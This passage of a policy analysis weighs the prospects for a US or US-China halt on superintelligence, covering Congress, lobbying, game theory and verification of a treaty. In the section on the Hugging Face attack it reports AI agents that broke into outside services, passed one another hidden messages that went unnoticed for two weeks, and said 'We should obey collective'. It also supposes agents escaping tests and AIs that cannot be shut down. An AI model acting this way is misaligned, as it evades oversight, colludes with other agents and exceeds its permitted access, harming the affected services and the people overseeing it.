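Some of this may be less firm than it sounds. In the same speech, Trump said American documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super," because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. Common Dreams concluded that he didn't know superintelligence had a specific meaning. If so, he was promising to encourage AI in general, and may never have considered a ban on uncontrollable systems separately. In an interview published the day before the election, he said a Democratic Congress would make him "Mr.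 Veto," then added that "at some point we'll probably make deals" (NPR).

Trump's deal so far is a voluntary accord, signed in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, under which internal and external auditors assess safety. The Associated Press reports that the accord left room for future regulation, but Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and believes the industry drives the stock market. A market crash that investors blamed on AI might therefore change his mind faster than another warning from scientists.

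Several Republicans in Congress want much more than self-policing. Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would require federal evaluation of advanced AI, defined as systems trained with more than 10^26 operations (U.S. Congress). A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office would set up an evaluation program and let people sue developers for harm. In the House, Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a frontier safety bill, according to LawAI, which studies AI law. He eventually wrote one with Lori Trahan. In September, ten representatives from both parties asked House leaders to speed up AI oversight bills (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

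Regulating AI in this way is compatible with building it as fast as the rules permit. Some campaigners who worry about superintelligence prefer such regulation to a ban. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar but asked for "a more measured approach." The four Republican senators needed to pass safety standards may already be willing to vote for them, but these proposals are little evidence that four would vote for a halt.

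### What the industry is paying for

Data center companies have attacked even the weaker of Sanders's two bills. The Data Center Coalition said a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This objection is aimed at people who have never thought about superintelligence but would oppose a measure that slowed their internet.

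The largest political donors in AI disagree about regulation, but neither side wants to stop frontier training. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a group of political committees that supports candidates who favor light regulation. Early in 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stricter rules. By comparison, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign in December to halt all frontier development, according to the Associated Press.

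Companies can also help shape the alternative to a ban. In October, Reuters and Politico reported on a draft bill that would let the government halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge, and no official could suspend development alone. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals the company had made earlier in the year, according to Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian account of the reports.

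A bill like that could win over Republicans and give worried voters a specific measure to support. It would also make a general halt harder to obtain, because a judge would have to find an imminent danger in a particular model, and people who want a ban mostly fear a model that nobody has built yet.

### What the data center votes meant

Data centers lost 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November, and campaigners have used those results to argue that the country wants a halt. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, makes the fullest case in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026). He argues that voters want a pause on AI development itself and expressed that wish by opposing data centers. He cites national polls and two races for governor. In Texas, Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who campaigned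 for an immediate moratorium on data center construction. In New Hampshire, the Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, adopted the same idea and won in a terrible year for her party.

The other reading is that people were voting on electricity bills, noise and land. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes much of the backlash to higher utility costs, noise pollution and other effects of sites that use a lot of power.

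The ballot results don't show which concern drove voters, since someone who feared superintelligence and someone who feared a higher electricity bill would have voted the same way. They may also overstate how strongly people feel, because campaigners tend to put measures on the ballot where they expect to win. Abbott's loss in Texas is weak evidence too. According to Wiblin, Democrats won every statewide office there, so Abbott might have lost whatever his opponent said about data centers. Ayotte's victory is better evidence that a moratorium can help a Republican, though being a sitting governor may also have helped her.

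Other polls support the local reading, at least as an explanation of how people voted. Very few voters named AI as their main issue, and safety and job guarantees won over many opponents of data centers. Krueger is probably wrong that these voters were asking for a pause on AI, though he could still be right that most of them would accept one.

Still, the coalition could be useful to a campaign for a ban. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, already has a petition supporting the Sanders and Casar bill. People who joined a local group to protect their water supply know how to fill a public meeting, and some might do it again over AI.

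Irreplaceable has modeled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which is a mixed precedent. The freeze movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In November 1982, voters in eight of nine states approved freeze measures, a result nearly as lopsided as the data center results. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution the next year, but the Senate rejected its own version. President Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in 1984. But he later signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, and some historians give the movement part of the credit.

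### How shocks turn into laws

When an idea has stalled in Congress, its supporters often hope that some event will force lawmakers to act. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains how this can happen. Officials notice problems, experts and advocates develop proposals, and the political mood shifts, mostly separately. Sometimes the three come together for a while, which Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates usually have their proposal ready long before the window opens, and look for a problem to attach it to.

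Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and which the public and officials learn about at the same time. The amount of damage didn't determine whether a law followed. Hurricanes did enormous damage but led to little new policy, partly because few organized groups were campaigning for any. Environmental groups were ready to respond to oil spills. Congress had argued about liability for spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

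That law raised companies' liability and made them switch to double-hulled tankers, but it didn't stop them from shipping oil. The accident at Three Mile Island also led to stricter rules but not a national ban. Laws passed after a shock often make an industry safer or more expensive but let it continue.

### Hugging Face, Coxon and the outages

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face meets most of Birkland's conditions. There is no serious doubt that AI was responsible, because OpenAI disclosed that its own agents carried out the attack. A release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that more than 1,000 agents sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. One agent wrote, "We should obey collective." MeriTalk reports that OpenAI later acknowledged access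 to four other services, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models.

Sanders did what Kingdon would have expected. He had the idea of a prohibition before the Hugging Face attack, since his data center bill quoted the Statement on Superintelligence in March, four months earlier. The attack gave him a much better example, and his September release relied on it heavily.

Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. Nothing had gone wrong, and nobody could check his prediction. But politicians probably found the warning more persuasive from someone who had worked on the technology and given up his job than they would have from a campaigner. Wiblin thinks that the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress.

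The cause of the November outages is much less certain. Fortune, which published Krueger's essay, ran a headline that week saying that four major American systems had broken in six days. Another said that the White House was "starting to admit" that rogue AI was attacking bank accounts and airline tickets. Such an admission would not establish that AI caused any of the four failures. Ordinary criminals, software errors and people using AI as a tool can also bring down computer systems. The outages would support the fear behind a ban on superintelligence only if an AI acting without instructions caused them.

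If investigators establish that AI acted alone, the outages could matter more than the Hugging Face incident, because nearly everyone has a bank account, while most people had never heard of Hugging Face. If they can't, each side will probably go on believing its own explanation. The outages don't seem to have dominated the debate in Congress so far. The Associated Press's long December 4 account of the debate mentions rogue cyberattacks and the risk of powerful chips reaching China, but not the outages.

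Five months after the Hugging Face attack, Congress had passed none of the proposed restrictions. The attack had prompted responses including two versions of a proposed ban, several narrower bills and a voluntary accord, but public opinion had barely moved. The attack seems to have affected mainly politicians, because they now needed a position on AI.

### Would a bigger shock be enough?

Wiblin argues that it will take another demonstration, at least as shocking as the events of 2026, to change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override him. He suggests that a small one might be an attack like the one on Hugging Face, except that it showed an AI seeking power over a long period or interrupted services ordinary people use. A large one might be an attack that disabled critical infrastructure, an AI that nobody could fully shut down, or a pandemic caused by AI. The November outages might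 be an example of the smaller kind if AI turns out to have caused them.

He expects the politics to be very different after a severe shock. AI bills so far have tried to improve safety while interfering with the companies as little as possible, but a furious public might want interference for its own sake. Most of the legislators involved would know little about AI, and they would have to explain their plan in one sentence, which he guesses would be "ban superintelligence." So he wants experts to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think.

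The history of other laws gives him some support. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill on prescription drugs was stuck in 1962 when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mostly abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress then passed a version that made companies prove a drug worked before they sold it, a requirement that is still the basis of American drug approval. It left out Kefauver's measures against high prices, which drug companies opposed and which had nothing to do with thalidomide. A shock can evidently make it possible to pass strong measures, but mostly those that address the harm people have just seen.

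Congress could respond to an AI incident with a narrower law, which makes a ban on superintelligence harder to pass. After a cyberattack, it could require companies to secure their models and test environments. After an AI-designed virus, it could regulate DNA synthesis. Either law would let worried politicians say they had dealt with the problem. One bill before Congress, the Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report incidents to the government and prepare responses ranging from a slowdown to a complete shutdown (Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026)). Congress might pass a measure like this instead of a ban after a frightening incident.

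Some shocks produce no law. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Four months later, the Senate voted on a proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers, which about 9 in 10 Americans supported. The proposal got 54 votes but failed because it needed 60.

A large enough shock can overcome this kind of resistance. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The law greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers, and officials had wanted many of its provisions for years. But it cost most businesses very little, while a halt on frontier AI would take away the main project of some of the richest companies in the country.

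The source of the shock would matter too. If an American company lost control of a model, people might want to stop American companies. If the model were Chinese, many would want the United States to build better defenses as fast as possible, and a ban could become less popular than before.

Wiblin is probably right that a halt while Trump is president would require a larger shock. But the shock wouldn't be enough unless the harm clearly came from the kind of system the ban would prohibit, and a finished bill was available before Congress settled for something smaller.

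### What a president could do alone

In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it pointed out that rival systems had the same vulnerability. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, later complained that the department had awkwardly resorted to an export law because it was worried about the models' hacking abilities (Mandiner).

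The episode is surprising because the administration behind it opposes mandatory licensing. It suggests that even officials who dislike regulation will act quickly when a particular model frightens them. But the order was temporary, applied to one company and dealt with the use of finished models, so Anthropic could go on training its next one.

The legal basis was also weak. LawAI describes the authorities behind the decision as ad hoc and possibly questionable, and says Anthropic received no due process. A president who tried to stop all frontier training this way would face better-prepared lawyers. Sanders told the Senate in December that AI should count as a national emergency, and a president can declare one without a vote. But the main emergency law for economic matters concerns transactions with foreigners, so it is a poor fit for an American company training a model in Texas. In 1952,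 during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills because Congress hadn't authorized it.

The next president could also revoke a halt made by executive order on their first day in office. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI within hours of taking office in 2025. To meet Barnett's standard, an order would need the support of every president for more than ten years.

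### What states could do

California has more influence over frontier AI than any other state, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Wiblin wants it to act immediately as a stopgap until Congress does. The state could ban training above a compute threshold within its borders, but companies already do much of their training in data centers elsewhere and could move more of it out of the state.

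A limit on sales would be harder to avoid. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, even though nearly all the pigs live in other states. California could similarly try to ban the sale of any AI model whose training broke its rules, and few companies would give up such a large market. But they could still train a model and use it internally, and some people who fear a loss of control expect it to happen first during internal use. California's voters can also pass a law directly, as they did with eggs from caged hens, so a campaign wouldn't need to persuade the legislature.

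Texas and New Hampshire will have governors who campaigned for limits on data centers, and other states might copy them. Developers would probably build where they were still welcome.

Congress or the courts could undo much of this. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the industry has pressed Congress to override them. A compromise on a federal safety law could easily include such an override, which would help the companies even if the federal rules were strict. State laws also put pressure on Congress. Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she is more hopeful about federal rules than she was a year ago, partly because states have started to legislate.

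### What the 2028 election could change

The simplest way to remove the threat of a veto is to elect a different president. With a supportive president, a halt would need 60 senators and 218 representatives, and Democrats would need only four Republican senators if they kept the seats they have. They could also abolish the 60-vote rule by simple majority, though they have so far been reluctant to. Without the rule, Republicans could repeal a ban as easily as Democrats had passed it.

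The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported in September that potential candidates had rushed to publish proposals on AI, and that Governor Wes Moore of Maryland had announced a plan to regulate it. Regulation is the safer position in a general election, since most voters prefer strict standards to a ban when given the choice. A candidate who promised a halt might do better in a Democratic primary, where voters care more about AI and a rival would have to explain why standards were enough.

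The Republican nomination could matter as much. A nominee who shared Bannon's view of superintelligence would leave both parties skeptical of the industry, and Republicans in Congress could then vote for a halt without defying their own president. If the nominee continued Trump's policy and won, the veto threat could last until January 2033.

Even a favorable result in the 2028 election might come too late. The next president takes office in January 2029, and passing a bill would take some months after that. Wiblin cites growing evidence that developers could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. If he is right, companies may have AGI before any president is willing to sign a ban.

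## Could the United States and China both agree to stop?

An American ban on frontier AI development would leave Chinese companies free to continue. Even a president willing to sign one would have to answer the objection that, although both countries might be safer if both stopped, neither can risk stopping while the other might carry on.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tested the objection with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They found that two entirely selfish governments could both prefer to stop if they thought losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. But the mathematics is simple enough to check by hand.

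### The race as a two-player game

The model has two players, which are rival states such as the United States and China. Each decides once whether to race or pause. A state that races develops superintelligence with ordinary precautions, and if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, a figure based on surveys of AI experts. A state that pauses puts safety first. In the model, this removes the risk completely but makes the state less likely to beat a rival that races.

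A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W is 1 when the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. When W and C are both 1, the gap in payoff between winning and losing the race is the same as the gap between losing and a catastrophe.

If both states race or both pause, the one with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1−s)/σ), where s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, set here at 0.85.

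### When a race becomes a question of trust

Suppose that the two states are equally capable, W and C are both 1, and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.50. If only one races, its odds of winning rise from even to about 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57. The same formulas give the other payoffs, including those for a believed risk of 30%:

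| Choices | Payoff to the first state at 15% risk | Payoff to the first state at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.05 |

At 15%, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation critics of a halt usually have in mind.

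At a 30% risk, a state that expects its rival to stop does better by stopping too, which becomes true at a risk of about 22%. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, because pausing alone is the worst result in the table. Both "everyone stops" and "everyone races" are therefore stable, and which one happens depends on trust. With these numbers, each state would have to be at least 71% sure that the other would stop before stopping became its better choice.

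In the formulas, riskier racing is also faster. If the risk rose to 30% with no gain in speed, racing against a state that had paused would be worth only 0.33, so stopping together would be even more attractive.

Roussel and colleagues keep the risk at 15% and raise C instead. In the same example, the two states could agree to stop once C passed about 1.6, and each would stop regardless of the other once C passed about 8.9. Many people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as losing a race to China, but neither government acts as though it believes both that and the 15% risk.

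A lead gives the two states different interests. Once C reaches about 1.4, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 should stop regardless of what its rival does, because it would probably win a slow race too. The state behind wouldn't stop until C reached about 3.6, even if the leader had already stopped, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. In this model, the American lead is a reason for the United States to stop and for China to refuse to, whereas President Trump treats it as a reason to keep going.

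### What the result depends on

The model's most important assumption is that someone still wins after both states pause, which makes the pause more like a slow, careful race than a ban. If a ban meant that nobody got superintelligence, the 0.50 in the table would become the value a government places on living without it. A government that put this value at 0.30, because it would forgo new medicines and economic growth, would go back to racing even at 30% risk. A government that mostly feared being dominated by its rival might value the ban at more than 0.50. The model is therefore better evidence that two states could accept a careful delay than that they could accept a lasting ban.

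The model also assumes that both governments perceive the same level of risk. If China put the risk at 30% and the United States put it at 15%, the United States would race, and China's best response would be to race as well.

The players in the model choose once, but real governments can move in stages, watch each other and resume development if the other cheats. That should make cooperation easier than the table suggests. But Roussel and colleagues expect a halt to be harder to sustain with more countries involved. They also point out that leaders facing an election may care more about the next two years than about their country's long-term interest.

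They argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing the open letters of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this happened before Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's order on AI. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence that officials are worried, but so far they have mostly led to talks.

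### The treaty that researchers have drafted

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is the most detailed plan for an agreement the two governments could sign. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. The council would start small so that it could change the rules quickly.

To enforce the draft's limits on training compute, the coalition would have to know where nearly all the world's AI chips are. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police find existing chips through sales records, power use, informants and surprise inspections, and track new ones from the factory. They reject voluntary registration because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Owners would have to move any sizable group of chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors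 would check whether the chips were being used to train new models or only to run existing ones.

The research limits would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods from an approved list. The draft would allow specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

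Countries outside the coalition would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If they still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then take stronger action to disrupt the project. The draft compares this with past interventions against violations of arms control agreements. A threat to attack another country's data centers could deter cheating, but it could also start a war, especially if the evidence of cheating was ambiguous.

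Even a well-enforced agreement would leave the chips in place, so a government that decided to break it openly might need little time to resume development. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose this because it would stop people from using existing AI and make governments less likely to sign.

The treaty's drafters acknowledge that under it the United States would lose its lead, companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspections would risk exposing secrets. They also say that the political will for it doesn't exist, so they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions as governments become more willing. Those first measures can build trust, but they don't slow training, and the drafters warn that delay makes an agreement harder to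 enforce because chips keep spreading.

### What inspectors could check

In an earlier survey of inspection methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assumed that any cheaters would be well-funded, skilled governments. They concluded that countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, but only if they let foreign inspectors into their data centers. Most less intrusive methods needed years of development.

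| What inspectors need to know | Method | State of the method in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Visit data centers, count chips and install cameras | Ready to use |
| Where the chips are | Chips that report their own location | Needed better protection against tampering |
| Whether chips are training a large model | Limit how much data can pass between groups of chips | Probably needed only minor changes to existing technology |
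| Whether chips are training a large model | Repeat some of the declared work to check the records | Needed a data center that both sides trusted |
| Whether chips are training a large model | Attach a secure processor to each chip | One version might take under two years to design and test |
| Whether a tested model is the real one | Run the test in a sealed part of the chip | Basic versions were close, but a government might defeat them |
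| Whether people are hiding something | Interviews and whistleblower programs | Likely to work, with strong precedents |

The limit on data is one of the more promising ideas because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model need to send out only text. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips and still let each group run a chatbot. The method requires inspectors on site, but they wouldn't have to read the company's code.

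Developers are also learning to train one model across many separate data centers. A government that wanted to cheat could divide a large training run among several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small facilities. None of the hardware methods would detect a researcher who worked out a better algorithm on paper.

Some of the missing technology may have progressed since 2024. A government that needs to be about 71% sure of its rival, as in the example, might accept imperfect inspections if they caught enough violations to make a secret project unlikely to succeed. Getting the two governments to let each other into their most valuable data centers could be harder than inventing the equipment.

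### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, the two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about incidents. In May 2026, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The last official talks on AI had been two years earlier. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

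Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel.

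The channel could still be useful. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might think the US government had ordered an attack. A quick and credible explanation could prevent retaliation. Regular contact about accidents might also give each side some of the trust that a halt would require, though the channel doesn't restrict what either country builds.

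Trump said he didn't want the United States to stop. Before his talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. Afterwards he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he saw no reason to open up the technology to a competitor.

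Xi and Trump met for a third time on November 19 in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's account, which China's internet regulator republished, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump named superintelligence, agriculture and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two sides also agreed to write an action plan, but it is for their relationship as a whole rather than for AI specifically. The account doesn't mention an AI slowdown or military uses of AI.

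The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that wasn't in the Chinese account. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. It may be sincere, but without a text the two armies can easily interpret "involved" and "major" differently. It also covers only the use of AI in war, so it would allow either country to build superintelligence.

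Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least some minimal limits on superintelligence would be good. Asked what he meant by minimal, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to a Hong Kong report by 張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would "control or stifle" the technology.

The White House says the two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence." Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording. If official American documents use "superintelligence" for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, negotiators of a ban will need another name for what they want to prohibit.

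### What China seems to want

Chinese leaders consistently say that AI must stay under human control, but they haven't proposed slowing its development. In Xinhua's account of the September talks, Xi says that the two countries should develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. "Human control" could justify anything from safety tests to a ban on superintelligence. Because these statements also call for more development, Xi probably means something closer to safety tests for now.

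Asked about Amodei's September essay, China's foreign ministry said that all parties should work together on AI. Its spokesperson warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt international governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei had called for a global slowdown, but he also asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. A Chinese official could object to those restrictions and still be open to a slowdown that bound both countries equally.

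There are small signs that such an offer might interest someone in Beijing. Li Yan heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank with links to the country's intelligence service. After the September summit, Li wrote in a Hong Kong outlet that the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which neither side will pause alone, so calls to slow down only make everyone speed up. Li proposed early warnings, incident reports and red lines for especially dangerous behavior, and added that the world would benefit if the two countries found a way to control the pace of development together. Li does not make policy, but researchers at such institutes rarely publish ideas they expect the government to find unacceptable.

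Scholars at Tsinghua University have been making a more modest case. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao points out that the heads of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu now talk publicly about AGI, safety evaluations and responsible deployment, as their American counterparts do. These executives are still trying to build AGI, so their concern is at most a step towards accepting limits.

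China would probably also want a different forum than Washington would. In 2025, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to set common rules, while the United States rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. A treaty between the two governments might suit American negotiators better, but it would undercut China's claim to speak for poorer countries that want access to AI.

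### Would shared fear be enough?

Skeptics can point to what both countries are doing. Soon after the Statement on Superintelligence appeared in 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a halt in America alone would give China an enormous advantage. It cited Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the official talks to a modest exchange of technical practices, without arms-control bargaining or discussion of export controls.

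Scher and colleagues think leaders would find the political will to stop if they understood how likely extinction was. This is plausible, since leaders don't want to die or lose power to a machine, and authoritarian rulers have more power to lose than most. Distrust doesn't rule out an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while each had missiles aimed at the other.

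But fear of AI can also make leaders race. Bessent says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using. Leaders who fear what a rival will do with AI have a reason to build faster. A cyberattack by a Chinese model could strengthen that fear in Washington, and an attack by an American one could do the same in Beijing. A shock would help a treaty most if both governments believed that the AI had acted against its own developer's wishes, because the fear that nobody can control AI is a reason to stop building it.

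Fear would also have to last through the negotiations. Each side would want to know what it could inspect, how many chips the other had, and what would happen to the chips it had bought or failed to buy. Existing disputes would make these questions harder to settle. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures.

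Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for China is what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington limits China's computing power. An American negotiator could offer to relax some of those limits in exchange for inspections, but the extra chips would make China better prepared to race if the agreement failed.

Shared fear is probably necessary for a halt, but it is not sufficient. The skeptics are right about the present governments, neither of which has proposed even a slowdown. That position need not be permanent, because a moderate increase in the risk a selfish government believes it faces can change what it wants. In the example, the believed risk had to rise only from 15% to about 22%. Someone would then still have to persuade each government that the other meant to stop.

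### Countries that control the chip supply

A few other countries could make a halt much easier or harder to enforce. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells equipment for printing the finest chip patterns. South Korean companies make much of the specialized memory they use, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and tools.

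If the United States and China agreed to stop, they could report every chip they made, sell chips only to monitored data centers, and build in devices that reveal each chip's location. A third country would struggle to assemble a large secret data center unless it had stockpiled chips before the agreement. The draft treaty's council could include states with this kind of leverage over the chip supply.

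They could also try to impose a halt on their own by refusing to sell. The Dutch government could stop ASML from shipping or repairing its machines, which would gradually reduce chip production. But the chips already in data centers would keep working for years, and developers would keep finding ways to use them better. The governments would also have to defy the United States, which helps protect most of them. Taiwan could hardly risk that while China claims the island. A joint refusal is therefore unlikely, though threatening one might win these countries a place in negotiations.

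The countries that supply China's chips may lose leverage over it. Bessent says that China is buying few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can get under license because it wants to build its own supply, and that it is probably many years behind. American export controls slow Chinese developers and keep more of the world's chips in fewer countries, which Scher and Thiergart say would make verification easier. But the controls also give China a strong reason to build chip factories that don't depend on foreign suppliers. Once it has them, its chips will be harder to count from sales records, and inspectors will need more access inside China.

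### Stopping alone

A halt in only one country would probably last as long as that country's lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Trump's estimate of the lead would make that a year or two. Both are far short of the delay of more than ten years in Barnett's standard, and Congress would face great pressure to repeal the ban as Chinese models caught up.

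China might catch up more slowly than these estimates imply if it has been learning from American models. In September, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies used the same technique. If the accusation is true, an American halt would remove one source of Chinese progress. Scher and Thiergart suggest that strict export controls and very strong protection of American models could even make an international agreement unnecessary for a while. That might extend a halt by a year or more, but it seems unlikely to last a decade against a country with its own researchers and, eventually, its own chips.

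A Chinese halt would delay AGI even less, since American companies are ahead and would carry on. But it would remove those companies' best argument against regulation. Scher and colleagues expect that if both countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years.

Stopping alone makes more sense as an offer. The United States could halt its largest training runs for a fixed period, let foreign inspectors confirm it, and promise to extend the halt if China did the same. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also held off. The test ban treaty followed within two months, though negotiators had been working on one for years. A country with a lead risks less by making this kind of offer than one that is behind.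 But if the lead is only six months, diplomats would have only that long to agree on inspections of Chinese data centers.

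## Would a halt last once it had begun?

The obstacles that make a halt hard to pass in the United States would also make it hard to repeal. Opponents would need 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign, so 41 senators could block repeal even after most voters had stopped supporting the halt. But a law can stop working without being repealed. For a halt to last, officials would have to keep enforcing it and update its limits as technology improved.

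### Why restrictions are hard to lift

A halt would create jobs that depended on it. A new department would hire inspectors, companies would sell it monitoring equipment, and both would have a reason to argue that the danger remained. Even some AI companies might come to accept the halt. A company that already owned one of the best models could keep selling it without spending billions on a successor or worrying that a competitor would release a better one.

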